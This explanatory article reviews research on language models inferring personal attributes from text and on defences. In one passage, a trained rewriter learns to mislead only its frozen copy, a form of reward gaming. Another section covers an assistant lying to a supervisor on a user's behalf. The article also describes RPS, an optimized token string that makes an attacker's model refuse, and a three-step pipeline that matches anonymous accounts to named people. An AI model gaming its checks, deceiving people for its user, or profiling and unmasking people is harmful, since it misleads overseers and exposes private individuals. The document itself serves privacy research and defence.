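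| After round 2 | My partner and I missed our ride home again after my late shift, and the weather has been awful. | Nothing with any confidence |

A masking tool might have deleted "husband" but left "Bybanen" and "ward". The second model is allowed to make details vaguer but not to invent new ones. Yan and colleagues reprint a version of its instructions in which "my husband" can become "my partner" but not "my wife".

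Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 for both roles and as the final attacker.

| Version of the comments | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Azure | 66.3% |
| Rewritten, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Rewritten, five rounds | 41.6% |

The paper describes a drop from 66.3% with masking to 45.3% with its method. Compared with the original comments, the drop is about twice as large. The guesses and explanations contributed much of this larger drop. Without them, GPT-4 hid less in five rewrites than the full method did in two rounds.

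Some of the remaining 41.6% comes from guessing. In some cases, such as a comment about shades of lipstick, the loop removed every mention of the author's sex, but GPT-4 still answered "female" because of the topic. Rewriting can't push accuracy on sex far below 50% unless it misleads the attacker, since random guesses are right about half the time. The method worked better on the details most useful for finding someone. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified the city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking. For labels that gave only a country, the figures were 46.1% and 59.2%.

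### What the rewriting costs

Deleting the whole comment would protect its author perfectly, so researchers also measure how useful the rewritten text is. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its readability and its closeness in meaning to the original. They averaged these ratings with ROUGE, a score based on how many words the two versions share.

Word-overlap scores favor masking, because a masking tool doesn't change the words it keeps. Shen and colleagues included two of these scores in their measure of usefulness. Masked text scored 0.83 on that measure, compared with 0.79 for adversarial anonymization, although its readability was only 0.37.

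People prefer the loop to masking. Staab and colleagues asked 50 participants to rate 200 anonymized texts and converted the ratings to scores between 0 and 1. Masking scored 0.38 for readability and 0.47 for preserving meaning, while the loop scored 0.89 and 0.73. Participants would have used 37% of the masked texts in an online conversation and 93% of the rewritten ones. However, each round of the loop lost some meaning, and the score for preserving it fell from 0.79 after the first round to 0.67 after the third. The participants were also judging synthetic comments rather than their own, and an author may care about losing a detail that wouldn't matter to a stranger.

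### Stronger attackers

The loop removes only the clues that its first model detects. A rewritten comment may stay online for years while models improve, so it should also withstand attacks by models stronger than the one that checked it.

Staab and colleagues repeated the attack with other models. Through four rounds of rewriting, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus inferred about as much as GPT-4. After the fifth round, the rewriting appeared about four percentage points more effective when tested with GPT-4 than with the other two, probably because it had focused on the clues GPT-4 relies on. Weaker attackers inferred less, so testing a defense with a small model makes the defense look better than it is.

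In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tested several defences against a newer attacker, the open model GLM-5. They used comments from the invented forum SynthPAI and a harder set of texts that convey personal information through context.

| Version | GLM-5's accuracy | Meaning kept | GLM-5's accuracy, harder texts | Meaning kept, harder texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
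| Masked by Azure | 61% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial anonymization with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 | 38% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

Masking did almost nothing here. The loop still worked, but GRASP, the method that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh propose, hid more, with a considerable loss of meaning. GRASP did little to hide income. Even at the most private setting, accuracy in inferring income from the first set of comments fell only from 56% to 54%.

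GRASP also spares users from sending the text they want to protect to a company's model, as the original loop requires. The original loop can run on a small local model, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that this tends to ruin the text. GRASP instead trains an 8-billion-parameter model for the task, using the same reinforcement method (GRPO) that Huang and colleagues used to hide the share of women in training data. The model writes several versions of a comment, and a frozen copy of it scores each one for privacy and usefulness.

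Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh found that the choice of reward affected how well the defense worked against GLM-5, a stronger attacker. When they penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead its frozen copy, and GLM-5 still inferred 43% of the attributes in the harder texts. When they penalized every confident guess, right or wrong, the model had to remove the clues, and GLM-5's accuracy was 38%. A defense that works against one attacker may therefore leave clues that a stronger one can use. GLM-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so an attacker using the best one available may infer more than these figures suggest.

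### Adding text that makes a model decline

Yan and colleagues combine rewriting with a different kind of defense. Their rewriting method, TRACE, extends the loop by Staab and colleagues. It uses a small open model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each word when it is about to answer. TRACE gives the rewriting model the 10 or 30 words with the highest weights, along with a step-by-step account of how an attacker would reach the guess.

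The second part, RPS, leaves the user's words alone and appends a string that makes the attacker's model refuse. Refusals often begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so RPS looks for a string *s* that maximizes

J(s) = log p("I") + β × log p("cannot" or "apologize", given "I"),

where the probabilities are those of the first two tokens of the attacker's answer and β is 5. The search starts with a fragment written by hand, replaces a few tokens at random and keeps any change that raises the score. It first works on "I" alone until its probability reaches 80%, then on the second token until that reaches 55%. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so Yan and colleagues used RPS only on open models.

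The table gives attackers' accuracy on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

| Attacker | No defense | Adversarial anonymization | TRACE | RPS | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 23% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 19% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 50% | 22% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 26% | 24% | – | – |

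On the closed models, TRACE did about as well as the older loop. It had a clearer lead on SynthPAI, where it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 34%, while the loop reduced it to 42%. On a small set of real Reddit comments, apparently with about 70 labels, accuracy was 30% with TRACE and 41% with the loop.

The near-zero scores for RPS overstate the protection, because an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. Yan and colleagues calculate that an attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would be right about 13% to 18% of the time on these comments. Always guessing the most common answer would probably do better.

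RPS partly carries over to other models. A string optimized on three Llama models also worked on two smaller ones that the search had not used. But Qwen 2.5 7B tended to start with a refusal and then answer anyway. A variant developed for such models pushes them toward a particular wrong answer, and it reduced Qwen's accuracy from 58% to 10%.

An attacker who suspects that RPS has been used can try to remove the odd text it adds. When GPT-4o cleaned the comments first, accuracy rose from 2% to 24% for Llama 2 and from 0% to 34% for Llama 3.1. Both figures are still well below the accuracy without a defence, perhaps because the cleaning missed some strings or deleted parts of the comments. The attacker could more simply use a closed model, since nobody can run the RPS search on one. RPS may therefore stop someone who profiles users in bulk with a small open model, but probably not someone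 who targets a particular person.

The string is assembled from random tokens, so it probably also looks like gibberish to other people on the forum. Yan and colleagues report that comments with the string remain 98% similar in meaning to the originals, but that score comes from a model that compares embeddings and doesn't measure how the comments read to people.

### Keeping what the message needs

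If Ingrid's post asks other nurses how they sleep between night shifts, hiding her job defeats its purpose. Shen and colleagues' method, IntentAnony, first identifies what a text is for, such as seeking contact or sharing information. It then lists the clues to each attribute and limits how much the text may reveal about it, with edits ranging from almost no change to complete removal. It should keep Ingrid's night shifts and remove the tram.

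On synthetic Reddit-style comments, this method reduced the attacker's accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, about the same as adversarial anonymization (36.5%), and kept the text closer to the original. On SynthPAI it hid less than adversarial anonymization, with attacker accuracy of 41.0% compared with 33.4%. Shen and colleagues obtained similar results when GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or GLM-4.7 ran the method instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one rewriting model, but not that it would withstand a stronger attacker. Shen and colleagues also state that the method offers no worst-case guarantee.

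The same idea applies to questions for a chatbot. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a method that tries versions of a prompt, starting with those that disclose least, until one still gets a useful answer. For example, the nurse can get a sleep schedule from a chatbot without naming their city.

When an assistant writes to someone on its user's behalf, the recipient can ask questions. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 792 invented situations, such as asking a supervisor for time off to attend a job interview. The assistant could leave out the reason, describe it vaguely or replace it with a plausible false one, such as a dental appointment. A simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model tried to infer the truth. Leakage scores range from 0 to 1, with half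 credit for guessing the right category. The table averages results over the seven models.

| Strategy | Leakage after follow-ups | Increase in exact guesses due to follow-ups | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 6.2 points | 0.95 |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 8.3 points | 0.82 |
| Describe it vaguely | 0.24 | 11.8 points | 0.81 |
| Replace it | 0.22 | 3.9 points | 0.94 |

Vagueness held up worst because it hints at what the sender is hiding and invites questions. Adversarial anonymization also relies on making details vaguer, so a forum user could undo much of its protection by answering replies to a rewritten post.

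Xiao and colleagues favor replacing the reason because it leaks fairly little and is highly useful. But leaving the reason out leaked less, even after the follow-ups. Replacing it also makes the assistant lie to the supervisor in the user's name, and the scores don't measure what happens if the supervisor finds out.

### How well people protect themselves

All these tools help only if someone suspects that a text reveals something and thinks to use them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 people in the United States for *Beyond PII*. Each read four short comments from SynthPAI and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one attribute per comment was inferable, but participants didn't know that.

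On average, they recognized 48% of the inferable attributes. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), which they evidently thought a model could not infer. In everyday life people probably notice less, since nobody asks them to look for clues.

Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute was inferable and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. The attribute was no longer inferable in 28% of their rewrites. ChatGPT, given one simple instruction, succeeded with 50% of comments. Rescriber, a tool that removes stated personal details, succeeded with 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general terms. These two figures exclude the roughly one in five comments in which Rescriber found nothing to remove.

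Rewriting is hard because a change in wording can leave the clue in place. In one comment, a taxi driver felt that people respected him more as he drove them around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which kept the clue, while ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them". ChatGPT did worse than a participant on a comment about the ghost in Munich's Residenz. It replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model still inferred Munich. The participant wrote about a local ghost story and an executed man, and dropped the word "ornate".

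Most participants reworded the comments, which was the least effective strategy. In a sample of 124 rewrites, rewording worked 37% of the time, deleting details 63%, generalizing 67% and adding ambiguity 71%. These rates are too high because Wang and colleagues chose a sample with about as many successes as failures, whereas only 28% of all rewrites succeeded. Adjusting for that gives roughly 18% for rewording and 43% for generalizing. The order is more reliable than the rates, although only 14 rewrites added ambiguity.

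### What providers can do

A provider can train its models to refuse requests to profile someone. In the 2023 tests by Staab and colleagues, the models from OpenAI and Meta never refused, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals were about comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a different safety filter may have caused them.

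Current models seem no stricter. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading models to name who wrote anonymous texts, and report that the models rarely refused. Naming an author is more invasive than guessing their age, so a model that agrees to do the first would probably do the second too. Models do sometimes hold back about their own users, as GPT-5.2 did in the small Japanese study described earlier.

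*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists instructions, further training and separate filters as defences against attribute inference, and calls for more work on all of them. One difficulty is that harmful requests look like useful ones. Adversarial anonymization, for example, depends on a model that will guess an author's city and explain the guess. When someone pastes in a comment and asks what it reveals, the provider can't tell whether the user wrote it or is investigating the person who did.

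Refusals and usage policies also work only where the provider controls the model. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and further training can remove its tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, matched GPT-4 as an attacker in most of the tests on rewritten comments.

### Why differential privacy doesn't stop inference

Providers can also train models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. This does nothing for Ingrid if the training data contains no record about her, and even if there is one, a model could still infer her city.

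The guarantee itself shows why. Suppose a developer trains a model without any data about Ingrid, and there is a 90% chance that the finished model answers "Bergen" when it reads her post about Bybanen. If the developer had included one record about her and trained with ε = 0.1, the guarantee would require this chance to be at least

0.90 / e^0.1 ≈ 0.81.

Differential privacy ensures that a model treats a person almost as it would if it had never seen her data, but such a model can still infer where she lives.

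The model uses the general link between Bybanen and Bergen, which differential privacy is designed to let it learn. *QuanText* (2026) cites earlier findings that differential privacy only weakly protects statistics about a whole dataset and may leave correlations between attributes exposed. For the same reason, it would do little to help the hospital hide how many of its patients have HIV.

Applying differential privacy to the user's text instead of the training data would address inference directly. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes methods that randomly alter a prompt until it could plausibly have come from many different prompts. The alterations can change the meaning, for instance by replacing a medication with a similar drug, which would be dangerous in a question about doses. It is also unclear what the privacy guarantee should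 cover, because language has no standard unit of sensitive information. A guarantee for single words can leave clues spread over several words intact. A strong guarantee for the whole message requires the altered prompt to look almost the same whatever the user wrote, so the chatbot can no longer answer the question.

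## Identification, stored profiles and the law

A single inferred attribute, such as an occupation, describes thousands of people, but several together may describe only a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reads an anonymous post and infers that its author is a woman in a city of 5 million, along with her age to the year and her occupation. If half of the residents are women, 1.5% are her age and one in 1,000 has her job, the number of people who fit is

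5,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.015 × 0.001 = 37.5,

or about 38. Someone who knows her could probably pick her out of such a list, and one more fact, such as where she went to university, might leave only her.

Multiplying the shares is correct only if the three attributes are independent. If nine in ten people in this occupation are women, about 68 women fit the description, while a man of the same age with the same job would be one of seven or eight. People with unusual combinations of attributes are therefore easier to identify. Knowing the woman's exact date of birth instead of just her age would also help the adversary a great deal, because the chance that another resident fits would then be about 10%.

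The calculation also assumes that every inference is right. GPT-4, at the accuracy it reached in the Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues, would get location, sex, age and occupation all right for only 47% of people if its errors were independent. The experiment also counted an age as right if it was within five years, and allowing for 11 possible ages instead of one lengthens the list from 38 people to about 410. An adversary with only these guesses would usually have a long list, and the author would often not be on it.

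### Matching accounts to people

Along with their demographics, most people reveal many other details online, including hobbies, former employers and opinions about films. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use all these details to identify the person behind an account.

They first tested a model that could search the web on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave the model a summary of each user's posts and asked who the user was. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and gave no name in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

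A second method works on large numbers of accounts at once. In one test, it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. **Search.** The program turns each summary into an embedding and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
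3. **Verify.** One model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none. A stronger model then checks that choice and states how confident it is.

The adversary accepts only matches above a chosen level of confidence. Raising that level gives fewer but more reliable matches. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of people whose account the method correctly finds.

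| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing listed attributes, such as city and employer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26% | 4% |
| Extract, search and verify | 54% | 45% |

The first row adapts a well-known attack that predates language models and matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Verification helped most at high precision, because embeddings are good at producing a shortlist but poor at identifying the right candidate.

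The other two datasets split each Reddit user's history in two, and the method tried to match the halves. The first covered 9,781 users who discussed films in both a general forum and a specialized one, and the method used only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In the second, the halves came from before and after a one-year gap. At 99% precision, the method matched about a third of 5,000 users from a pool of 10,000.

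### What the matching could not do

The Reddit tests matched two halves of the same account but did not identify anyone by name. The Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are easier to identify than most.

The researchers' only test on people who had not revealed their identities used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They had no answer key, so they checked the matches by hand and could not be certain.

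In the main tests, every person also had a matching account in the pool. A real adversary often can't know whether the person has one. If a share π of the people searched for have a match, then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f),

where *r* is recall, *w* is the share of people with a match for whom the method picks the wrong account, and *f* is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any account at all.

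Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the attack would still find 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. The experiment was too small to support this. That precision requires *f* to be at most about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 users without a match. If *f* were actually one in 10,000, a test of that size would still show no false matches about 61% of the time, and precision would be only about 8%. The attack is therefore much more convincing when the adversary already has reason to think the person is in the pool, as an employer would when looking for the employee behind an anonymous complaint.

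Newer models will probably do better, since letting the verifying model reason longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%. Refusals are unlikely to prevent these attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or comparing.

### What ChatGPT remembers

A company that runs a chatbot usually knows who its users are and can learn more about them from every conversation. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT's memory, a feature that saves facts about a user for later chats. They asked 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. The histories of 65 of them contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

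ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers counted an entry as requested if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". The phrases they list are all English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share may be somewhat lower. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete them.

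GPT-4o labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time. The 28% figure is probably too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A note in someone's account that they enjoy hiking would normally count as personal data, even without a name or address.

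Sensitive data, such as health or religion, appears in 7% of entries, a group that overlaps with the 28%. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such information unless the user asks. But 7% is about 140 entries, and users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 84 entries of any kind. If the labels are right, ChatGPT saved at least 60 or so sensitive entries without a detected request.

The study also reports psychological insights in 52% of the entries. These are usually less intimate than they sound, because nearly three quarters of these entries record a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others are more personal, such as a note that the user has felt lonely despite having friends and family.

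Most entries repeat what the user said. GPT-4o compared the entries with each user's full history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Dash and colleagues also state that 84% of entries are directly grounded in what users wrote. Based on their description of the method, this figure seems to be the average share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's messages. That is weaker evidence, because common words are likely to appear there whatever the entry says.

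The study covers only entries saved before the donations. OpenAI's help page still said on January 23, 2026 that ChatGPT may save details without being asked. Besides individual entries, ChatGPT can compile a longer profile from a person's past chats, and Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces one. It described an avid birdwatcher "with a particular fondness for pelicans" and listed the months in which the subject had come up. The person agreed about the pelicans but said they had other interests too.

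### Curiosity more than alarm

People may react to such profiles less negatively than privacy researchers expect. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that showed what a model could infer from them. Each user rated about 12 inferences, half of which they picked themselves and half of which the tool picked because they seemed sensitive.

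Participants rated their comfort with the 215 inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Afterwards, they rated themselves 4.3 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset", and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

Wrong inferences caused discomfort much more often than right ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they considered inaccurate (65%), compared with 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (9%). In one wrong inference, a participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the tool attributed a detail from it to the participant.

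Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 if ChatGPT used the inference to improve conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it and 2.3 if other companies' tools used it to act for the user. People reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot but not with the others.

These results come from a small group of people who were very familiar with AI and willing to upload their chat histories. They also saw the inferences in private, and nobody acted on them. An inference that seems interesting in a research tool might be alarming if an insurer used it to set a price.

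### Age estimates and advertising

OpenAI already acts on one inferred attribute, age. In January 2026, it began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. This differs from asking a model to read someone's messages, although "usage patterns" is a broad term.

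If ChatGPT's age prediction system estimates that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to a version with extra protections, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The estimate can change, so the system can also move someone who has used the adult version before. When the system is unsure, it treats the user as a minor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*.

Some adults will end up in the teenage version. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of users are minors, and that the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would then belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults in this position. To correct the mistake, they may have to give Persona, an outside company, a video selfie or an official ID showing their full date of birth.

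Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has also introduced advertisements based on the context of a conversation. Showing an advertisement for running shoes in a chat about running requires only the topic, but choosing one because the user's questions suggest a low income or an illness would require inferring something about the person. Several participants in the study worried that advertisers would exploit such weaknesses.

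### How the law treats inferred facts

Under the GDPR, a fact about an identifiable person is personal data whether the person stated it or a company inferred it. Article 9 gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age, sex, location, occupation and income are not on the list, so most of the attributes in the author profiling experiments get only ordinary protection.

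The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that the stronger protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to file declarations of private interests, which named their spouse or partner. An ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. The Court held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

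The 2022 ruling fits attribute inference, but perhaps too broadly. GPT-4o could often tell Democrats from Republicans by what they wrote about subjects other than politics. If any text from which a model can infer politics counts as sensitive, a large share of ordinary writing does, and that share grows as models improve. One narrower reading would count only data that someone actually uses to infer a trait, but this would leave people exposed once their data are public. Another would count only data that reveal a trait with some certainty, which requires a threshold that the ruling did not set.

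The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

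This test is mainly about memorization. Like differential privacy, it does little to protect Ingrid Solberg, the invented nurse in Bergen, if the training data contained nothing about her. The GDPR would still apply to whoever collects her posts and has a model profile her. But it exempts purely personal activities, which might include a curious neighbor pasting her posts into a chatbot and telling nobody.

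California's privacy law includes inferences in its definition of personal information, but only those that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes or abilities. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself from public sources. The business does not have to reveal how it made them if the method is a trade secret. The law applies mainly to larger businesses and data brokers.

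### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its digital omnibus package. A leaked earlier draft would have limited the stronger protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, undoing much of the 2022 ruling. The Commission removed that change before publishing its proposal, to the relief of the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

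The published proposal still would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected this change when it agreed its position on October 21, 2026. Results like those of Lermen and colleagues make the definition important. Under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable already depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used", and a search that costs a few dollars is more likely to be used than one that takes an investigator several hours.

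The Council kept an exemption for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI and added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In the Commission's version, as described in a note by the Council of the EU, the exemption applies only if a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains anyway. A company that set out to guess its users' religion would not qualify, but one whose chatbot encodes religion in its hidden states as a by-product might. That would make overlearning easier to justify legally.

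A second AI provision concerns "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets companies use personal data without consent if their interests outweigh the person's. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the Council's text would presume a legitimate interest for almost any use of data in connection with AI, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by contrast, recommends adopting both AI provisions as the Commission proposed them. Even on noyb's reading, people would keep a right to object in certain cases, but they could use it only if they knew about the processing.

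None of this is law yet, so the existing definition of personal data and the 2022 ruling remain in force. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, as counted in noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

### When the inference is wrong

At 90% precision, one in ten of the people an adversary names does not own the account. If the accounts in the Hacker News test had belonged to whistleblowers or people making threats, the 25 people wrongly named could have lost their jobs or been visited by the police over posts they never wrote. They would also find it hard to clear themselves, because a model picks a wrong match when many of that person's details fit the account.

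The law gives people some protection from wrong inferences. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU Court of Justice said that the stronger protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company that wrongly labels someone as gay or ill therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out the mistake. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and both it and California's law give people a right to have errors corrected.

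Correcting an inference is harder than correcting an address, though. "Probably under 18" can accurately record a system's estimate and still be wrong about the person. Deleting the entry may not help for long, because the system can draw the same conclusion from the next conversation. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to see which messages led to an inference so they could dispute the reasoning as well as the result.

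Errors matter most when a company acts on them automatically. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as loan refusals. The Commission wanted to loosen this rule too, but *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the member states dropped the change from their first compromise text. The rule does not cover a landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant, reads that she is probably ill and rents the flat to someone else. Other laws may forbid this, but she is unlikely to learn why she was turned down.
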